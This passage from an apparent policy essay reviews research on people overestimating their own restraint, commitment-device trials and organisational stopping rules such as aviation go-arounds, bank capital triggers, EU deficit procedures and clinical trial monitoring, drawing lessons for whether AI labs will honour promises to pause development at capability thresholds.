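The evidence mostly suggests that people don't learn from having been wrong about their own restraint. Nordgren cites a 1984 study of pregnant women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia. Most changed their minds once labour began, and women who had already had children were just as likely to misjudge the pain as first-time mothers. Heroin users, despite their experience of craving, valued an extra dose of a substitute drug less when they weren't craving heroin than when they were.

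Accurate information about oneself doesn't always prevent overconfidence either. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study in which chess players were overconfident about their skill even though they knew their official ratings and understood what the numbers meant. The researchers had fixed their method in advance, which makes this one of the more reliable results in the field, though it concerns ability rather than restraint.

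Experience of one kind of pressure also may not help people predict how they would respond to another. In one of Nordgren's experiments, hungry people had no more insight into fatigue than people who were neither hungry nor tired. Hunger and fatigue are very different, as Nordgren notes, and more similar states might have taught people more. Still, a lab that has held back a product for three weeks to fix a security flaw shouldn't assume it knows how it would handle a year-long pause while a rival takes its customers.

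People seem to predict their own restraint better when they are already under pressure. The craving smokers in Sayette's experiment did not undervalue their next cigarette, and the hungry people at the cafeteria chose snacks they were better able to leave alone. Frequent practice with quick feedback probably helps too, since someone who makes the same choice every month has many chances to notice a mistake. But women usually give birth only a few times, and a lab making its first pause has no earlier one to learn from. People also tend to remember their old predictions as closer to the truth than they were, though a lab's dated, written promise makes that harder.

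### From a smoker to a company's board

None of the percentages above can serve as an estimate of the chance that a lab will break its promise. Bodily craving comes on within hours, passes, and acts on one person who has the cigarette within reach. A board can take weeks over a decision, commission advice and hear from people who disagree. Commercial pressure also leaves records, such as sales figures and investors' emails, which leaders can reread. Loewenstein's explanation depends on a feeling that memory cannot bring back, so it applies to them only partly. The labs also already had competitors when they made their promises, so their leaders were not calm in the way a person is after lunch.

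Some evidence points to an empathy gap outside bodily drives. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions, and so weren't yet curious, were much more likely to take the chocolate. Nordgren recounts another experiment, in which students said whether they would perform an embarrassing mime in front of their class a week later for a small payment. When the week was up, far fewer were willing than had said they would be. Nordgren called the extension to emotions such as fear tentative, which seems right. *Craving money?* proposes that a run of monetary gains can produce something like craving and distort later choices. If so, the distortion should shrink when people commit themselves before they see any results, which is at least an argument for making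 promises early.

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that boards deliberate. How much this protects a lab depends on whether the board's reasoning supports restraint or giving in. In the three studies of *The Push and Pull of Temptation*, temptation led calm people to direct their attention and reasoning towards self-control, but in people who were already hungry, craving or aroused, the same mental processes favoured giving in. *Thinking before sinning* found that the more tempting people thought a treat was, the more they used the justifications for having it that the researchers offered them. A board that meets while a rival is preparing a launch could deliberate at length, in good faith, and produce a well-argued case for going ahead. Having several people deliberate does not rule this out, because confidence tends to spread among people who work together.

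Direct evidence about executives is thinner. Dunning told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that chief executives who want to merge with another company tend to offer a price that assumes they will run it very well, and that share prices tend to fall on the day of the merger as outsiders make their own assessment. He suggested hiring independent consultants. His example shows overconfidence about skill, and a chief executive who overrates their skill could still judge their own restraint accurately. But people who found a company to build a technology they consider dangerous presumably have more faith than usual in their own judgment.

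Dunning's finding probably applies best to AI labs, because it doesn't depend on craving. It requires only that people judge others by their circumstances and themselves by their intentions, and nothing about running a company prevents that. A lab's leaders may find it obvious that a competitor with the same investors and the same promise would give way, yet feel sure that their own concern for safety would stop them from doing so. They may well care more than the competitor does, but the students who expected to buy a daffodil presumably cared about cancer patients too, and many of them didn't buy one.

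The link between confidence and exposure to temptation also carries over fairly well to labs, though the size of the effect may not. A lab that is sure it could stop has less reason to stay well short of the point where it would have to. It can begin a training run that may cross a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready, or put off hiring security staff, on the grounds that it will halt if it must, much like a smoker who holds a cigarette, confident of not smoking it. By the time a test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, the lab has already paid for it and would give up more by stopping than it would have a few months earlier. A less confident lab would have started on the safeguards sooner and might never have needed to pause.

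A public promise differs from a private forecast, and some details of the snack experiment are more encouraging than its main figures. When Read and van Leeuwen's helpers came back after a week, many people felt they ought to take the snack they had ordered, and the helpers had to remind them that they could have whatever they liked. Looking back over their data, Read and van Leeuwen also found signs that people who had planned to eat fruit were somewhat more likely to do so than they would have been without a plan. Even a trivial commitment seems to have some hold on people until someone tells them it doesn't count. A company already has that assurance in writing if its framework lets it revise the terms whenever it sees fit.

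In Kellogg School of Management's *The power of temptation* (2009), Nordgren argues that a system which relies on people controlling themselves will fail because of the restraint bias, and asks how much oversight business and political leaders need. The experiments on smokers and snacks are not enough to settle that question. Dunning's advice is more modest and easier to follow. When a prediction matters, people should ask what others would do in their place, or let somebody else make the prediction. A lab's leaders could start by writing down the odds they would give a rival that had made the same promise. Even those odds would probably be too generous, since people in the daffodil study also overestimated what others would do.

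## When commitment devices work for individuals

People who doubt their own restraint can lock their savings away, or hand over money that they lose if they fail. Economists have offered such devices to thousands of people in randomised trials. Some devices changed behaviour on average, but in four of the five main trials described here, half or more of the people who signed up did not follow through, and many lost money by signing.

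### Why a weak penalty can be worse than none

Most of this research starts from present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin analysed a person who has to do something exactly once and can put it off. When the unpleasant part comes immediately, even a small bias can severely harm people who don't know they have it, because they keep expecting to act later. People who know about their bias avoid the most severe harm.

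In the model, a person making a choice multiplies any later benefit by a number called beta (β), which is below 1 for anyone with present bias. Immediate costs count in full. Beta-hat (β̂) is the person's belief about what their beta will be when they make a future choice. Sophisticated people know their true beta, and fully naive people expect a beta of 1, meaning no bias. Partially naive people expect some bias, but less than they will have.

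Suppose someone plans to give up a habit. Stopping has an immediate cost c of 7 and a later benefit b of 10. The person weights future payoffs by β = 0.5 relative to immediate ones, but expects to weight them by β̂ = 0.9 when the day comes. Months ahead, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so the bias shrinks them equally and stopping looks worthwhile. The person also expects to go through with it, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 is more than 7. On the day, the benefit feels like only 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 7, so the person keeps the habit.

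A penalty for carrying on can close this gap if it is at least

c − βb = 7 − 5 = 2.

A penalty of 1 is too small. Stopping would feel like a loss of 2 and carrying on like a loss of 1, so the person carries on and incurs the penalty. A penalty of 2 is just enough if it is due immediately. If it came as late as the benefit, the person would discount it by half too, so it would have to be 4.

The person in this example would not choose any penalty, because they expect to stop without one. The same is true of anyone whose β̂ is above 0.7, the ratio of the cost to the benefit. People who choose penalties that are too weak understand themselves a little better. Someone with a β̂ of 0.6 expects the benefit to feel like 6, which is 1 less than the cost, so they agree to a penalty of 1. If their true β is 0.5, they need a penalty of 2, so they fail to stop and have to pay the penalty they chose.

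In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) proves a general version of this result. Partially naive people who choose the smallest penalty they think will work always choose one that is too small. People with a little self-knowledge can therefore end up worse off than people with none, since the person with a β̂ of 0.9 also fails but pays no penalty.

### Locked savings and cigarette deposits

In the best-known trial, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006), a bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients an account that paid ordinary interest but allowed no withdrawals until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. After a year, average bank balances had grown by about 81 percent more among clients who received the offer than among a control group.

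That average came from a minority of clients. Of the 202 who opened an account, half never made another deposit after the first. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, only six reached it within the year. The extra savings came to about $8 per person offered the account, and average savings were not clearly higher than in a third group that bank staff had only visited and encouraged to save. The account kept people from withdrawing money but did nothing to make them deposit it.

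Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a stricter device on smokers in the same region. Those who signed up put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed or missed the test. Eleven percent of the 781 smokers who received the offer signed up. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

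Two-thirds of those who signed failed the test. Yet smokers who received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass a surprise test at twelve months, when they had no money at stake. Since only about 9 to 15 percent of the control group passed, this was a large improvement for a cheap programme.

It is less certain that the deposits caused the improvement. In the largest wave of the trial, if everyone who missed the twelve-month test is counted as a smoker, 18 percent of those who signed had quit, compared with 10.7 percent of those who declined the offer and 8.5 percent of the control group. People who declined far outnumbered those who signed, so they account for about two-thirds of the extra quitters relative to the control group's rate. Giné and colleagues suggest that merely hearing about the offer may have prompted some people to quit. Chance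 could also explain part of the difference. Two of the three researchers had ties to stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

### Letting people choose their own penalty

A device that lets people set their own penalty should work especially well if they know how much pressure they need. John tested this with another Philippine bank. Clients agreed to make regular deposits towards an expense such as school fees, and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The penalty had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos, depending on their savings goal. Eighty percent of clients chose the minimum, which was about a day's wage.

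Fifty-five percent of those who signed defaulted. Of the 63 defaulters, 35 made no deposit after the first, and 31 lost everything they had put in. The other 51 clients completed their plans and saved enough to raise average savings among everyone who received the offer by 429 pesos, about three times the effect of a locked account that John also tested. The stricter device therefore did more good on average, even though most people who chose it failed.

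Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of the defaults. Answers to John's survey implied about a 3 percent chance of illness, job loss or another emergency in any week, but 31 percent of clients gave up right after the opening deposit. Among people whose answers showed present bias, those who reported strong temptation were less likely to sign up, but chose higher penalties if they did. This fits the model, but clients with little say over the household budget also defaulted more often, perhaps because their families objected. Some clients seemed to learn from defaulting, since 71 percent of defaulters declined to order the account again, compared with 35 percent of those who had finished.

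In India, self-chosen penalties had even less effect. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, offered about 1,700 villagers with or at risk of high blood pressure a way to commit to three doctor visits. One group could pay 135 rupees in advance and get 15 back at each visit, instead of paying 30 each time. Another group could also pay the fees in advance but chose how much extra money to put at stake, and over 80 percent of those who signed up put up no extra money.

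About 14 percent of people took either contract at full price, and between 26 and 39 percent did when it came with a discount. Neither contract had a detectable effect on visits. Depending on the contract, 62 to 77 percent of the people who paid never saw the doctor. Reminders made no difference, so forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the reason. Bai and colleagues estimated that people's actual self-control (β) averaged 0.365, while the self-control they expected of themselves (β̂) averaged 0.795. In their simulations, slightly stronger contracts would have increased people's losses. A small increase in the stake makes failure more expensive for everyone who still fails, and it may change few people's behaviour.

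### Signing up for the wrong reasons

Economists have often treated willingness to sign a commitment contract as evidence of self-knowledge, since someone without a self-control problem has no obvious reason to restrict their own choices. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of an American gym. Participants chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Many gave up the guaranteed payment, including 64 percent when the target was 8 visits.

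The researchers then offered the same people a contract that paid $80 only if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, although hardly anyone needs a commitment device to exercise less. People who took a contract to go more were also more likely to take one to go less. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that participants had confused the two offers. They think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, and that others may just have liked saying yes.

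Another result suggests that signing a commitment contract isn't a sign of self-knowledge. The researchers showed some participants their own past gym attendance and told them that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This made the participants more realistic about themselves and less likely to sign a contract to exercise more. That makes sense if a contract is risky, because people who better understand how often they skip the gym see a greater chance of losing the $80. Brodeur reran Carrera and colleagues' analysis in 2024 and confirmed the main results.

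Some people who seek commitment devices understand what they are asking for. *Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) reports a trial in which most of 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India were willing to give up substantial payments for incentives to stay sober. But a signature doesn't by itself show whether the person foresaw a weakness, misread the offer or wanted to please whoever was asking. The same doubt applies to a company that signs a pledge at a summit.

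| Trial | Device | Signed up | Effect on behaviour | Those who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Locked savings account | 28% | Balances up about 81% after a year | Half never deposited again |
| Giné and colleagues | Deposit lost if a smoker fails a test | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 points more passed at twelve months | 66% failed |
| John | Regular deposits with a self-chosen penalty | 27% | Balances up 429 pesos | 55% defaulted |
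| Bai and colleagues | Prepaid visits to a doctor | 14% (26 to 39% with a discount) | None detected | 62 to 77% never attended |
| Carrera and colleagues | $80 at stake on gym visits | 64%, 49% and 32% for 8, 12 and 16 visits | 3.5 more visits with the 12-visit contract | Lost about $8 to $19 on average, by the researchers' estimate |

### What held people to their plans

John compared earlier trials of commitment devices and found that success rates well below half were common. The clearest exception was Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan's trial with data-entry workers. Workers could choose a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed a target they had set themselves, and those who chose it met their target 97 percent of the time. The penalty was large and came quickly, but the workers had also set cautious targets, so many might have succeeded without it.

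A large stake is not enough by itself. In a study of commercial weight-loss bets that John also lists, people staked an average of $143, and only 20 percent won. The smokers who passed their test at six months had about 1,080 pesos in their accounts, while those who failed had 277. The bigger stakes may have helped, but smokers who were already succeeding also had more reason to keep depositing. The five main trials did not vary how quickly a penalty arrived, so the case for immediate penalties rests mainly on the model.

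In the trials that changed behaviour most clearly, somebody else held the stake. The smokers could not withdraw their money during the six months, and the bank used a test strip to decide what happened to it. John's bank took an opening deposit large enough to cover the minimum penalty. Clients could choose a higher penalty, but the bank had no sure way to collect it if they stopped saving. John also sent the penalties to charity because many clients distrusted banks and might have suspected one that profited when they failed.

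The smoking test was hard to dispute because the strip gave a reading from 0 to 15 and only 0 counted as a pass. But a clear test can still measure something narrower than the promise. Smokers knew the date of the six-month test up to four weeks ahead and could pass by abstaining for a few days, so Giné and colleagues put more weight on the surprise test six months later.

People can also look for ways around a commitment device. Clients with locked savings could not change their goal once they had set it, but someone saving towards a fixed amount could have briefly borrowed the missing sum from a friend and then withdrawn everything. Ashraf and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone did this. Most clients also bought a locked money box that they could easily have broken open, although only the bank had a key.

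Human contact may matter as much as any of this. Most of the smokers were offered weekly visits from a bank employee who would collect their deposits. Of those offered visits, 12 percent signed up, compared with 4 percent of the others. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits. Someone who expects a collector every week has to face another person when they give up, which is itself a small, immediate penalty.

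### The cost of a rule that cannot bend

Even if people tend to choose penalties that are too weak, the strongest possible device isn't always best, because circumstances change and breaking a promise is sometimes the right thing to do.

In the earlier example, stopping is worth 10 − 7 = 3 when seen from a distance. Suppose there is also an even chance that new facts will raise the cost of stopping to 15, so that stopping would leave the person 5 worse off. With a penalty of 2, the person stops if the cost stays at 7, but carries on and incurs the penalty if it rises to 15. The average result is half of 3 minus half of 2, or 0.5. With an outright ban on carrying on, the person stops in both cases, and the average is half of 3 minus half of 5, or −1, which is worse than having no device. Any penalty above 10 would have the same effect as the ban, because the person would stop even at a cost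 of 15.

The ban's one advantage is that it works however strong the person's bias is. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the penalty of 2 would fail but the ban would still hold. People who are overconfident about their restraint therefore need a stronger device than they think, but many of them are also unsure about the future, which calls for a weaker one.

This also explains why sensible people may refuse to commit. In John's model, someone who knows their own weakness may see that a penalty large enough to work would be ruinous if they lost their income and could not save. Uncertainty can also quickly reduce the value of a commitment. In one simple version of Carrera and colleagues' model, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants any commitment contract if there is at least a 20 percent chance that the cost of acting will exceed the benefit. So some people who turn down a binding promise may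 do so because they have thought harder about what could go wrong, not because they are overconfident.

A device can allow some discretion without losing all its effect. John's clients could fall up to two deposits behind without triggering the penalty, and they paid only a small fee to catch up. John also cites a theoretical result by Amador, Werning and Angeletos that people who value both commitment and flexibility do best when they must save a minimum amount each period and can decide the rest themselves.

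The penalty can also rise with the size of the failure. With a single threshold, someone sure to miss it has no further reason to try. The gym contracts also led people to put off exercise early in the month, then go more often than was worthwhile near the end to avoid losing the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that a modest payment for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise with much less waste.

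Both Philippine savings trials also let clients withdraw their money without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The bank in the earlier trial required a hospital bill, a death certificate or a letter from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months of either trial. This suggests that a rule can have narrow exceptions and still bind people, although many clients had so little money in their accounts that the paperwork may not have been worth the trouble.

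In the worked example, an exit that opened only when stopping would be a mistake would keep the whole gain of 3 and avoid both losses. Such an exit requires someone other than the person under temptation to decide when it opens. A bank clerk can check a hospital bill, but a claim that circumstances have changed since the promise is much harder to check, and the person making it usually wants it to be true.

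## When organisations stop at limits they set themselves

A smoker who has deposited money with a bank still decides alone whether to light the next cigarette. In an organisation, one person can set a limit and another can decide whether to stop at it, which should help if the second person is under less pressure. Airlines, the US Congress and the governments of the European Union have all set limits that require a burdensome stop or correction once a measurement crosses a line. Reviewers later checked what happened when those lines were crossed and found that the least burdensome stop had one of the worst records of compliance.

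### Landing from an unstable approach

An airliner coming in to land should be on course for the runway at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps down, by about 1,000 feet above the ground, or 500 feet in clear weather. If it is too fast, off course or sinking too quickly below that height, pilots call the approach unstable, and airlines generally require them to "go around", which means climbing away and trying again. A go-around burns extra fuel and usually makes the flight a few minutes late.

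Flight crews rarely abandon the landing when an approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 percent of those end in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and crews would abandon about 12 of them.

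The foundation, an aviation safety nonprofit, commissioned two surveys to find out why. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report the results in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. In the first survey, 2,340 pilots described either their last landing from an unstable approach or their last go-around. If a pilot had recently experienced both, the researchers picked one at random to compare accounts from similar pilots.

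Pilots reported that pressure from their employers had little influence on whether they landed or went around. Those who had landed rated commercial pressure at 1.60 and pressure from the company at 1.25, on a scale where 4 meant a strong influence. Those who had gone around gave nearly the same ratings. No more than 7 percent of any group said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 percent said it reprimanded them for continuing an unstable approach.

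The two groups differed much more in how dangerous they thought the situation was. On a six-point scale, pilots who had gone around rated the risk at 4.20, compared with 2.36 for pilots who had landed. Fifty-six percent of the pilots who had gone around remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 percent of those who had landed. Many of the pilots who landed later regretted it.

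The pilots were reporting from memory, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. The researchers randomised which event a pilot described, but could not randomise whether the pilot went around. So the survey can't show that a low sense of danger caused the landings, though that is a natural explanation.

Pilots also think the limits are too strict. In a separate exercise, they said they could still correct their speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet, well below the usual 1,000. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, and each one gives the crew another reason to think the limit is too cautious.

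They may be partly right. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, but they concede that the studies behind this figure are somewhat subjective. Crews also report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. Some of the 388 crews in the example above probably made the safer choice by breaking the rule.

Blajev and Curtis therefore suggest letting crews adjust some limits before they begin their descent, within bounds that the airline sets, so that they can still use their judgment but do so before the pressure begins. If the rule requires touchdown within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, the crew might agree beforehand to allow ten on a long, dry runway, but would confirm that seven is final on a short, wet one.

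The second survey asked airline managers how often crews followed the rule. Thirty-four of them estimated the rate for the whole industry, and their average was 20 percent, about seven times the true rate. Fifty-four estimated the rate at their own airline, and their average was 34 percent. Managers who reported the rate in their airline's flight data gave an average of 44 percent. The managers' estimates were higher for their own airlines than for the industry, just as Dunning's students rated themselves above others in the daffodil study.

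The sample of 128 managers was small, and some may work for airlines with unusually good records. But most managers gave no figure, although 91 percent worked at companies that analyse flight data. The managers most worried about the problem were also more likely to say they could only recommend changes, not make them. An airline can apparently have a strict rule, break it almost every time and collect the data that would reveal this, while the people in charge believe crews follow the rule fairly often.

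### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Blajev and Curtis explain part of this with "normalisation of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It means that people in an organisation come to accept departures from a standard as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm.

The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets assumed that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings sealing their joints, but it did on several early flights. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, studied the damage each time and concluded that the remaining safety margin was acceptable. After a worse case in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches until the problem was resolved. The manager responsible for the boosters waived the constraint before each later flight, including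 Challenger's.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching the space shuttle Challenger below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA officials challenged their evidence, which was incomplete. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and then recommended launching. The engineers later said they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

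In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed that they were acting responsibly. A smoker who gives in to a craving, by contrast, knows that lighting the cigarette breaks the promise. In the shuttle programme, each decision moved the standard a little, and the next decision started from the new standard. People who expect to notice when they are tempted may not recognise this gradual shift as the thing they promised to resist.

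An AI lab could follow the same path if it tested a series of models, each slightly closer to a capability threshold. Each time, staff might find a sound reason why the warning sign was less serious than it looked, release the model and see no disaster. By the third or fourth model, a result that would once have alarmed them might look routine. Comparing each new model with the original threshold, not just the last release, would make the drift easier to see.

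### Closing banks before they run out of money

Pilots ignore a warning that comes often and usually proves harmless. American bank regulators had the opposite problem, because their warning came too late.

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators allowed weak banks to stay open, and the losses grew. Critics accused the regulators of forbearance, which means declining to apply a rule even though its conditions hold. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which took away some of the regulators' discretion.

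The triggers are based on a bank's capital, which is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. A bank whose capital falls below 8 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, counts as undercapitalised and must submit a plan to rebuild it. Regulators impose stricter requirements at lower levels. Once a narrower measure of capital falls to 2 percent of total assets, they must generally close the bank within 90 days, unless the bank's main regulator and the federal deposit insurer both agree on another course and document their reasons.

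The system had an easy start, with no American bank failures from June 2004 through January 2007. The financial crisis followed, and Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to review how the rules had worked.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that 569 banks fell below at least one of the lower capital thresholds between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and all of them cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the system's main purpose was to prevent such losses. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the insurer's list of problem banks at the end of the period. Forty-six had merged or closed with little or no loss to the fund. Only the remaining 30 were still open, no longer undercapitalised and not on the problem list.

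Another 25 banks failed without first falling below the thresholds. Their typical loss was 29.1 percent of assets, compared with 27.7 percent for the banks that had gone through the process. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO found that the process might have reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but a difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

Capital is a late signal because banks can delay recording losses. A simplified bank with $100 million in loans and $92 million in deposits has $8 million in capital. If borrowers stop repaying $6 million of the loans, but the bank still hopes to recover the money and has written nothing off, its reported capital is still $8 million. When it writes off the $6 million, its capital drops to $2 million and it falls below several thresholds at once. In GAO's data, 40 percent of the failed banks that went through the process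 entered it below the first threshold.

Overdue loans were one better signal. At the banks that later failed, they began to diverge from those at healthy banks in 2006, well before most of the failures. GAO calculated that a one-standard-deviation rise in such loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 percent to 7.8 percent. GAO had already warned in *Bank Supervision*, published in April 1991, before Congress passed the law, that capital typically lagged behind a bank's other problems.

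Regulators could have acted sooner on their own authority. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, more than 80 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within the two years before they failed, typically for about 21 months. In a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, regulators took no enforcement action against half of them until the last six months before failure. Congress had removed most of the regulators' discretion to hold off once a bank fell below the capital thresholds, but they often waited while banks were still above those thresholds, when action would have done more good.

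Regulators did get faster after a run of bank failures in a short time. Among the banks in the sample that failed after June 2009, only about 22 percent had faced no enforcement action until their last six months.

GAO's figures probably understate what the rules achieved, because the comparison of losses includes only banks that failed and leaves out any that the rules saved. Officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than required to stay clear of the thresholds, and a bank that avoids trouble this way does not appear among the 569. State regulators also found the closure rule useful when they were under pressure to let a bank stay open, because the deadline gave them the authority to close it and steps to follow.

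The rules may also have been harder on small banks than on large ones. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely to get financial help or extra time. During the crisis, regulators used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks because they thought letting them fail would endanger the whole banking system. A frontier lab might similarly argue that pausing would damage the economy or national security, and that argument would grow stronger as more people depended on its models.

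### When France and Germany judged each other

In 2003, everyone could see the numbers, and hardly anyone disputed that two countries had exceeded the European Union's deficit limit. A late or disputed trigger therefore doesn't explain what happened to the deficit rules that year.

The Stability and Growth Pact requires EU governments to keep their annual deficits within 3 percent of national output and their debts within 60 percent. Germany was the pact's main advocate. The pact's supporters worried that once countries shared a currency, some would borrow too much and leave the others to bear part of the cost. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the figures and recommends action, but the Council, where member states' finance ministers vote, decides whether to act.

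*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) traces the two cases. In January 2003 the Council found that Germany had an excessive deficit, and in June it found that France had one too. It gave each country a deadline to act. In the autumn, the Commission concluded that France had not taken effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate. It asked the Council to confirm this and to order both countries to cut their deficits. If they still failed to comply, the Council could require a deposit that earned no interest, and could turn it into a fine after two years.

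On November 25, 2003, the ministers voted on the Commission's recommendations but did not reach the required majority. They instead adopted their own conclusions, which put the procedures against France and Germany on hold and relied on promises the two countries had made.

The Commission and the Council differed little on the terms. Both wanted to give France and Germany until 2005. The Commission wanted France to cut its deficit by 1 percent of national output in 2004 and Germany by 0.8 percent, while the Council settled for 0.8 and 0.6. Dutzler and Hable argue that the size of the cuts was not the main obstacle. The Commission's version would have taken the Council to the last step before sanctions, which it had never reached, and a majority of ministers shied away.

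A country under examination could not vote on the order against itself, but France could vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's. Other governments with growing deficits expected to be next, so ministers had reason to be lenient with colleagues who might soon be judging them. Dutzler and Hable consider this mutual support essential to the outcome.

The Commission sued and won only in part. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had no right to replace the agreed procedure with one of its own. The court could not annul the failed vote, because a vote without a majority produces no decision. The rules set out when the Council should decide but not what would happen if it didn't, so a procedure could stall simply because too few ministers supported the next step.

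The episode fits a longer record of countries breaking the pact's rules. Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, compared each country's figures with the pact's four main rules from 1998 to 2019 and found that countries complied in just over half of cases. The differences between countries were large and lasting. In VoxEU's summary of the data, Luxembourg, Sweden and Estonia were among those that complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied a third of the time or less. The countries that broke the rules most often also did so by the widest margins.

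This rate is hard to compare with the pilots' 3 percent. It includes prosperous years when a government could stay within the limits without giving anything up, whereas the pilots' figure counts only approaches that had already exceeded the limits. On the other hand, Larch and Santacroce ignored the pact's legal exceptions, so some of the cases they count as breaches were permitted.

Governments have since rewritten the rules several times, most recently in 2024, and the Council still makes the decisions under them. By November 2026, ten countries were in deficit procedures, and the procedures for eight of them, including France, were on hold, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). The holds don't necessarily show leniency, since the eight must still follow the Council's recommendations and the Commission judged France's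 budget plan for 2027 compliant. In the other two cases, Bulgaria and Hungary, the Commission has asked ministers to find that the government took no effective action, a finding ministers refused to make about France and Germany in 2003.

### Stopping a clinical trial

Medical researchers have a better method. In many large trials, neither the doctors nor the sponsor can see how the treatment groups are doing during the trial. A separate committee of statisticians and physicians reviews the results at set intervals, using stopping rules that the researchers wrote before the first patient enrolled.

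The rules are statistical because anyone who checks often enough will eventually see an alarming result by chance. If a committee used the ordinary 5 percent standard at each of five evenly spaced checks, a treatment with no effect would have about a 14 percent chance of looking harmful or helpful at least once. A common solution is to require very strong evidence at the first checks and less at later ones. The committee therefore knows in advance how bad a result must be at each check before it should consider stopping the trial.

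The Women's Health Initiative, a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tested combined estrogen and progestin in more than 16,000 women after menopause. Many doctors expected the treatment to prevent heart disease. In 2002 the monitoring board found that breast cancer had crossed the limit set for it in advance and that the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The board recommended stopping, and the researchers ended that part of the trial about three years early, although this meant giving up a large investment and a widely held belief.

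The board's members had no product to protect, and their careers did not depend on the trial continuing. They also saw the results first, so the people who wanted the trial to succeed could not explain the data away before the board judged it. The arrangement still leaves room for discretion, because monitoring committees usually treat a statistical limit as a strong guide and advise the sponsor, who makes the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also only advises, but the chief executive it advises appoints its members.

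The comparison with an AI lab is imperfect, mainly because the sponsor of this trial was a public agency with no hormone pills to sell. A company testing its own most promising drug would have more to lose, making it more like a lab with a finished model. One well-known trial also can't show how often sponsors follow their committees' advice.

### What separates the stops from the failures

| Case | Clarity of the trigger | Who decides | Cost of stopping | Visibility of a breach | What happened |
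|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | Clear limits, which many pilots consider too strict | The crew | Fuel and a few minutes | Recorded in flight data, rarely public | About 3% abandoned |
| US bank capital rules | Clear numbers that arrive late | Regulators outside the bank | Restrictions, or loss of the bank | High once a bank fails | 270 of 569 banks failed, all at a cost to the fund |
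| EU deficit rules, 2003 | Clear numbers | Ministers of the member states | Spending cuts or higher taxes | High | Council put both procedures on hold |
| Challenger | A formal constraint, but disputed evidence about cold | NASA and its contractor | Another delay to the launch | Low outside the programme | NASA waived the constraint and launched |
| Women's Health Initiative | Statistical limits fixed in advance | Independent board advises, sponsor decides | Ending a large trial early | High | Stopped about three years early |

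Pilots have the poorer record even though they lose so little by going around, so the burden of stopping can't be what matters most. They often continue because the trigger keeps going off when they see no danger. The bank rules had the opposite fault, as their trigger usually went off when the danger was real but too late to avoid a loss. GAO describes a trade-off in which a sensitive trigger forces healthy banks into expensive precautions, while an insensitive one misses banks that are about to fail.

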